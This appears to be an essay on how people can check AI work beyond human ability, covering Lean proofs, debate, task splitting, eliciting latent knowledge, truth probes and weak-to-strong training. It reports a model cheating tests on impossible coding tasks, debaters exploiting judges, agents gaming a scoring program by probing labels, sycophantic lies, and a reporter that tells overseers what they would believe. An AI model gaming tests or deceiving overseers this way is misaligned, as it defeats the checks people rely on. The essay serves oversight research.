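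The questions are also short-term. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives Tesla's deliveries in the first quarter of 2026 as a typical example. A model that forecasts these well could still forecast the 2040s poorly, and testing that directly would take until the 2040s. To get some information sooner, Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Testing on past events is quicker, but the model's training data may cover them.

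### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has the strongest check. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, includes a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The program can check a proof even if no person could have found it or can follow it.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979, on the same day. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs, but the determinant is quick to calculate and the permanent appears not to be. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic proved that for an n × n table, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows at least as fast as

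exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Any polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k · log n), so an exponent above 1 on the logarithm is enough to overtake every polynomial eventually.

Both proofs came with Lean versions. Anthropic's is 73,000 lines long and OpenAI's about 440,000, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also explains that Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one the paper describes. The formal version could leave out an assumption or define a term differently. For example, Lean's standard library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A statement copied straight from a textbook can therefore mean something slightly different in Lean.

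People can deal with this problem much more easily than they could check the proof, because they only need to read the statement and its definitions, a tiny part of the 73,000 lines. Small differences elsewhere between the Lean code and the written paper do not matter if the formal statement is right. Aaronson expects people to use such differences to dismiss the proofs, but he considers the Lean versions stronger certification than a mathematics journal would normally require.

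A proof of a famous conjecture is good evidence of superhuman ability, because the best mathematicians had decades to find one. But it does not show how often the system succeeds. A company could try a hundred open problems and announce only the two it solved. To measure a success rate, somebody has to choose the problems in advance and count the failures. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) did this in October with ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each of five AI systems had one attempt per problem, and about 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The result is a fair success rate, but only for problems that people can solve and grade.

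Running a program is a weaker test than checking a proof because it covers only the cases someone thought to try. It can also reward cheating. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks.

A correct answer may not demonstrate the ability a test is supposed to measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of a problem meant to test mathematical analysis, which a model solves by bisection, repeatedly halving a range of numbers until it closes in on the answer. Every step is correct, but the model has not done the analysis. Judge models could flag such shortcuts, but on the same 300 solutions, Claude flagged 25.8% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. Judges also missed shortcuts on problems that were too hard for them, so this check becomes less reliable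 as problems get harder.

### Having models argue opposite sides

Most answers cannot be turned into Lean code. Debate is one way to help a person grade them. Two models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. This should help if false claims are harder to defend than true ones against a capable opponent looking for mistakes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with non-expert human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, in which a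 single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate therefore helped, but 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for grading when guessing would be right half the time. Combining several judges' votes with weights raised accuracy to 65.3%. The effect varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

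A different experiment, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), suggests why the results vary. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. The critic could agree with the solution, so no model had to defend something it considered false. The judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones was about 14 to 16 points higher than with consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. The other two pairings showed no clear effect.

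Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit with less computation, and further rounds added nothing. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

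The main objection to debate is that a judge who cannot check an argument may reward whichever side is more persuasive. The judge could test a critic's counterexample on these coding and logic problems, but has nothing similar to test when the claim is about the effects of a new economic policy. Training could make this worse, because a model rewarded for winning debates may learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debaters did learn to exploit the judge, even though training improved their mathematical reasoning. They also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking (getting high marks without doing the task properly), compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's marks. Whether debate training helps or harms may therefore depend a lot on the debate's rules.

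Elasky and colleagues describe a study of four kinds of oversight game in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the models and the judge, but every method worked less well as the supervised system got stronger.

### Splitting a task into parts

Another way to help graders is to divide a task until each part is simple enough to check. Lean proofs are the ideal case, since a computer can check every step and how the steps fit together.

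Without such checks, splitting a task can make the result less reliable. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 95% of the time, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time, assuming independent errors. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the mistakes at each step, raises no false alarms, and has the model retry each step it flags once. The chance that all ten are right then rises to about 93%. The software described in *Maestro Order* (2026), which coordinates several models, therefore splits a task only if it can verify each part separately. Otherwise, it has the model solve the whole task at once and checks the result.

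Many tasks do not divide this neatly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that parts can lose the context that makes them meaningful. A reviewer who sees only one chapter of a business plan may miss that it contradicts another. Experimental support for this family of oversight methods is also limited, according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026).

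Dividing the graders by expertise is an alternative for tasks that can't be divided, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) takes this approach. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but can still say that it isn't heart disease. Such answers can be enough to estimate a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has K options and, for each, an expert correctly rules out one wrong option chosen at random. A model that is wrong will have picked the excluded option one time in K − 1. If the model picks it on a share q of all questions, its accuracy is

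A = 1 − (K − 1)q

With four options and a q of 2%, the model's estimated accuracy is 94%, even if the experts didn't know any of the correct answers. This estimate is too high if experts tend to rule out only the obviously wrong options, because a good model will rarely choose those even when it is mistaken.

Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute make the strongest objection to splitting tasks. They argue that when research on whether a new AI system is safe is split up, some parts still require difficult judgments, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the world. Somebody also has to combine the results, and can make mistakes even if every part is correct. Suppose each of five tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if all five rely on the same assumption,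 and there is a 5% chance that it is false and the tests are therefore useless, the chance that all five miss the system is at least 1 in 20. A grader who checked the tests one at a time would not see the problem.

### Strategy and research judgment

Answers are hardest to grade when the criteria are unclear and people's judgments are unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues put choosing research directions in this category. Whole scientific fields have chosen badly. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because researchers could test the idea. But if a model advised a research agency to abandon a promising field, people might never find out what researchers in it would have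 discovered.

Rewarding a model for research that human reviewers approve of may make its mistakes harder to find, because the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. One response is to train and test models on easier tasks whose results people can check, and hope that the ability carries over to harder ones. A model that is excellent at three-month forecasts is probably better than average at three-year ones, but researchers cannot tell from the short forecasts how much better it is, or whether it beats the best human forecasters.

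Long-range strategies can't be graded by their outcomes, which come too late and are too few. Suppose a model's strategies succeed 70% of the time and those of the best human planners succeed 60% of the time. A study would need about 350 comparable strategies from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for month-long advertising campaigns. But a country gets only one attempt at a twenty-year energy plan, so if it follows the model's plan, nobody can find out how the human planners' plan would have done.

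## Whether a model's internals can show that it knows more than people do

When people cannot judge a model's answer, they might still learn something from the activations behind it. Suppose a model that reads medical scans labels a patient healthy while its activations indicate a tumour. Someone could make three separate claims about this case: that the model has a belief it did not state, that the belief is true, and that the belief rests on a pattern for which radiologists have no concept.

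Activations can be evidence that a model has an unstated belief or uses an unfamiliar concept, but they cannot show by themselves that the belief is true. A model that was wrong about the tumour could have much the same activations, so a biopsy would be needed to check. In the rigged-calculator case, the activations helped to show where Claude's answer of 491 came from, but confirming that 491 was right required doing the arithmetic.

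### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

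Chess made this possible because game results show who plays better. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so the moves it selects are a good answer key even when nobody understands them. Players have also long recorded their games, so researchers have a fair idea of what people already know.

To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and looked for a direction v in its activations that separates the two:

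minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse continuations. Minimising the sum leaves most entries of v at zero, as the sparsity penalty does in an SAE. A usable version also has to exclude v = 0, for instance by requiring a minimum gap between the two sides. For something AlphaZero's moves avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

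Many of the resulting vectors fitted only one position or represented something players already knew. The researchers first filtered them by testing whether each concept could be taught. For each concept, they collected positions that illustrated it and used as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move on less than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

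The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of these directions:

novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

They kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A positive score means that an idea is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but people may still know it. A grandmaster might understand a plan and avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

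Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions and went on to new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
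| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonably good evidence of improvement.

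It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. The researchers acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that AlphaZero's solutions may have made the players more inclined to try strange moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations, as the random positions did for the machine students.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and about sacrifices, but this combination surprised them.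 The researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common.

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable measure in chess, but if four economists agreed with an economic model more often after being trained on its answers, they might have learned something or they might have adopted its mistakes.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

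Even the results can mislead people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that controls the SmartVault, a building that contains a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions would stop a burglar, but others would let the burglar replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

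To forecast the video correctly, the prediction model presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Extra cameras would help, but a capable enough system might fool them all.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases in which they were sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds where the prediction model represents the diamond and reports what it finds, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and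 people can't label those cases correctly.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because training would then favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, a perfect simulator agrees with every label, while the direct translator disagrees with those 50.

This doesn't show that real training would produce a human simulator. The aim was to find a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough to reject a method. The direct translator might be simpler to learn, since the prediction model has already computed where the diamond is. But a developer can't tell from a low error rate in training which reporter they have.

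Activation oracles are reporters of this kind, trained on questions with known answers. When the subject model knows something that a well-informed reader doesn't, an oracle that does well on those questions may still give the answer the reader would expect.

### Looking for truth without labels

One way to avoid imitating human labels is not to use any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe (a simple classifier on activations) using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average for all "yes" statements or all "no" statements, so that the probe can't simply read the last word.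 The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", and training minimises

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the other term is lower when one of the probabilities is small. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.9, which contradict each other, give 1.45. CCS uses the same logic as consistency checks on a model's outputs, but to find a direction in the activations rather than to find errors.

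On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, and probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence of unstated knowledge, because the right answers were still in the activations when the model gave wrong ones.

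Swapping every "true" and "false" in the probe's answers doesn't change the loss, so the loss can't show which version is more accurate, just as agreement between judges can't show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Burns and colleagues scored both versions and kept the better one, which requires some known answers. They suggest that logic could also identify the more accurate version, since "A and B" is true no more often than A alone.

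A more serious objection is that other things besides truth change when a statement is negated. Suppose every question comes with Alice's opinion. A probe that reports whether Alice agrees with a statement can get a loss of zero, because if she agrees with "yes" she disagrees with "no". This objection comes from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds that people may be unable to detect the feature a method is using.

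A person's beliefs would also pass the consistency test. Someone who watches the SmartVault's video and thinks the diamond is there also thinks that "the diamond is gone" is false. A human simulator is therefore consistent too, and CCS is no reason to prefer a direct translator over it.

Methods without labels also depend on the model already having the right concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method in which a model produces its own training labels. When the hidden rule was that poems mentioning the sun were better, the method did no better than chance, because nothing about good poetry suggests that rule. It was more successful at identifying the gender of a blog's author, a task at which pretrained models are much better than people. Prompts with human labels did not bring out the models' full ability. This kind of task is useful for testing superhuman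 knowledge because the correct answers come from records about the bloggers rather than from human guesses.

### How well truth probes work

Researchers can also train probes on statements they know to be true or false, then test the probes on other statements. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found early on that such probes failed even on simple negations.

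How well a probe detects truth depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, they nearly always labelled true negated statements false and false ones true, but probes in middle layers handled negation well. The early probes may have failed because early layers register whether words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in "Paris is not in France".

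Probes can also detect much more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probe results with those of a classifier given only the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier was 50% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations, which is chance, while probes on two Llama 2 models were 96% and 99% accurate. But probes on the same models did badly when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. They were 7% accurate for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one.

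Detecting unstated beliefs matters most when a model's statements differ from its beliefs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes, especially in middle layers, could usually still recover the right answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B generalized across five kinds of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which the model says something false to please the user. The probes worked better on models that had not yet been trained for chat, so chat training may change how a model represents the kind of lie an auditor would want to catch.

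Correctness probes have a slightly different job, which is to predict whether a model's own answer is right. They can do this without learning anything about knowledge, for example if wrong answers tend to be longer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to say whether the added word was appropriate:

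| Model's answer | Added word | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

With equal numbers of all four, neither the length of an answer nor the added word predicts the target by itself, so the probe has to combine the word with information about whether the answer is right.

Bhandari and colleagues trained these probes on one set of trivia questions, using three models with two to three billion weights, and tested them on two other sets. The probes' AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. The probes outperformed ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons, but the two types also used activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The harder set was about obscure and often ambiguous names, and models often responded with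 requests for clarification, which the scoring counted as wrong answers.

An AUROC of 0.7 might help people decide which answers to check first, but it is far too low to certify an answer that nobody can check. These were also small models answering trivia questions, and people had written the answer key. A probe trained on questions people can answer has the same weakness as the SmartVault's reporter, because it may have learned to recognise what people consider true rather than what is true.

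Suppose researchers solved these problems and could read a model's beliefs perfectly. If those beliefs were right 95% of the time on questions with known answers, the model's belief about an untested drug would deserve some trust. How much would depend on how closely the drug question resembled the others, which the probe can't show. To test that belief, the researchers would need a clinical trial or some other check that doesn't depend on what the model believes.

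### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Instead of reading a model's knowledge, developers could train the model to use it, with labels from people who know less than it does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by putting a weak model in the place of the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those partly wrong labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

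PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student trained on its labels 72%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A student that reproduced all of the weak model's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the weakest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even if they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when their supervisors were close to them in ability, and almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. On predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, they recovered only about 10%. That is the least encouraging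 result, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best point would have raised recovery on the language datasets by 15 percentage points, but the researchers could only find that point by looking at the correct answers.

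They also warn that real supervision could be harder than in their experiments. Their models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so the ability may have been easy to bring out. Superhuman knowledge wouldn't appear in the training text in the same way. Training text also contains far more about human mistakes than about the mistakes of small models, which could make human supervisors easier to imitate, and the human simulator is an extreme case of such imitation.

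According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a strong model can, under certain assumptions, outperform its weak teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Researchers can measure this disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but to prove from it that a model outperforms its supervisors, they would need to know that the assumptions hold. A strong model can also disagree with its teacher because it has learned something false.

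Moving to a new kind of question can hurt a model's performance more than weak labels do. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others. Even with correct labels, the change lowered performance by 5.2 percentage points on average. Weak labels lowered it by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the method. A developer who supervises a superhuman model may face both problems, because people can label only the easier questions.

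By 2026, AI agents were doing much better than people at finding training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a student with four billion weights on labels from a weak model with half a billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses CCS to look for a truth direction inside the student. It takes the end of the direction that agrees more often with the weak labels to mean "true", so the labels only have to be right more often than not.

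The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to elicit the model's own judgments.

The agents could submit answers to a scoring program any number of times, and some of them cheated. For example, an agent could work out a correct label by changing one answer and checking whether its score rose. Stricter rules could stop some of this, but it is harder to remove the need for correct labels, which the score is based on. On a task that no person can grade, the agents would have no PGR to improve, and nobody could tell a method that recovers 97% of the gap from one that recovers 23%. Researchers therefore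 have to show that such methods work on tasks with known answers first, and hope that they also work on tasks without them.

### Whether a weaker model can label a stronger one

An explainer less capable than its subject model is in a similar position to a weak supervisor. Tests of explainer size provide little evidence about this case, because the explainers were usually at least as capable as the models they labelled. Bigger explainers helped up to a point in those tests, but the results could be quite different for a subject model with concepts that its explainer lacks.

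The best argument that weaker explainers will be good enough is that different minds seem to arrive at many of the same concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. *asot natural abstractions and alphazero* connects this with the natural abstractions hypothesis, which says roughly that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so any good learner will tend to find them. If the hypothesis is right, a stronger model will mostly have the concepts a weaker one has, perhaps in a more precise form.

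Some evidence from language models supports this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found that larger models used human-understandable concepts in ways that better matched the concepts' meanings, over a thousandfold range of computing power. However, the developers had trained these models to be interpretable, so ordinary models may not follow the trend. *CritICL* (2026) found that weak and strong models from the same family tend to fail in similar ways, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.88 in two families. A weak model may therefore be a decent guide to how a stronger model in its family behaves, but it may also miss the same things, which would make it less useful for explaining the stronger model.

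An explainer also has an easier task than the subject model, because it only has to see what a set of examples has in common, not invent the concept. The grandmasters would probably not have found AlphaZero's plans on their own, but they seem to have learned something from a few puzzles.

The main weakness of the convergence argument is that a search for human concepts can find only human concepts. AlphaZero could represent every idea in the chess books and many others that such a search would miss. When Schut and colleagues searched without human labels, they found vectors that AlphaZero's games explained better than human games did. This suggests that convergence is incomplete, but it doesn't show how common such concepts are, because the vectors were a small part of what the network represents and the search selected for novelty.

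A concept that is unfamiliar to people may still look familiar to an explainer. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) gives the example of a feature labelled "sentiment". The label is reasonable, but the model's concept probably differs systematically from the human one, and a familiar word makes this easy to forget. If the two concepts agreed on 95% of passages, the label would score very well on any of the usual tests. The other 5% would look like noise, even though those passages might contain everything the model knows about sentiment that people don't.

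I expect weaker explainers to be good enough for most units even in very capable models, since most text is about ordinary things. Their failures would tend to cluster in the subjects where the model is furthest ahead of people, and where people are therefore least likely to notice them.

### Concepts without a word

If no existing word fits a concept, researchers can make one up. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* recommends this because people already coin words such as "doomscroll" when a description would be too long. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) turns the idea into a training method. The researchers add a new token to a model's vocabulary, place it in ordinary sentences next to examples of a concept, and adjust only the numbers that represent the token.

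The model can then often describe the new word in English. The researchers test a description by substituting it for the word and checking whether the model behaves the same way. Some descriptions pass this test even though they look odd or irrelevant to people, and the researchers call these machine-only synonyms. A label can therefore work as an instruction to a model even if it means nothing to people, so tests on models alone can't show that people understand a concept.

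Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models should teach people their concepts in conversation. A model would keep track of what a person understands and choose its explanations and examples accordingly. The grandmasters could learn only from AlphaZero's moves and couldn't ask why it chose one plan over another. A model that could answer such questions might teach more, including concepts that don't fit into a one-line label.

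This approach relies on the model cooperating, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept that it is less suitable for high-stakes work with models that might be deceptive. They also accept that it is hard to evaluate, because the person's responses are part of the method. A student who feels they have learned something may have understood the model or may only have heard a convincing explanation. Asking the student to predict what the model will do on new cases would help to distinguish the two. It would show whether the student had learned the model's concept, but not whether the concept describes the world accurately.

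### Hiding a field of knowledge from the explainer

Researchers could test weaker explainers directly by creating a gap in one explainer's knowledge. They would train two explainers of the same size on the same text, except that they would remove everything about one field, such as organic chemistry, from one explainer's copy. Both explainers would then label the same units in a subject model that performs well on organic chemistry. Half of the units would respond mainly to organic chemistry and half to another technical field, with the two halves matched for layer and for how often the units are active.

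A scorer that knows chemistry would grade all the labels, using near misses from within the field so that "chemistry" alone wouldn't be good enough. Suppose the results came out like this:

| | Chemistry units | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer that knows chemistry | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Explainer without chemistry | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The explainer without chemistry is slightly worse in general, which accounts for 0.02 of the difference. The remaining 0.16 would come from its lack of chemistry knowledge. A remainder near zero would support the view that a capable explainer can work out unfamiliar concepts from examples.

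The researchers should then grade the same labels with a scorer that also lacks chemistry knowledge. If its scores also fell, people could use low scores as a warning that a model has concepts that the explainer lacks. If it gave the bad labels high scores, the usual tests would fail to detect the problem, and a model with more knowledge than its explainer would look well understood.

The failed labels would also be worth reading, because a confident wrong label could mislead an auditor, while a vague one such as "unclear" or "technical terms" would be fairly harmless. The explainer could next run experiments on the subject model, or ask it questions, to see how much of the 0.16 can be recovered. That would test the agents and the teaching proposal under the same conditions.

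Removing a field completely is difficult, because chemistry also turns up in recipes, crime novels and shampoo labels. The experiment may also be too easy. People developed chemistry and wrote its textbooks in ordinary language, so even its strangest concepts connect to other things the explainer was trained on. A concept that only a machine has used might have fewer such connections. A chess version could get closer to that case by having explainers trained on different amounts of chess writing label AlphaZero's own concepts. Researchers could then grade each label by how much it helps a player choose better moves, and check the moves by playing out the games.
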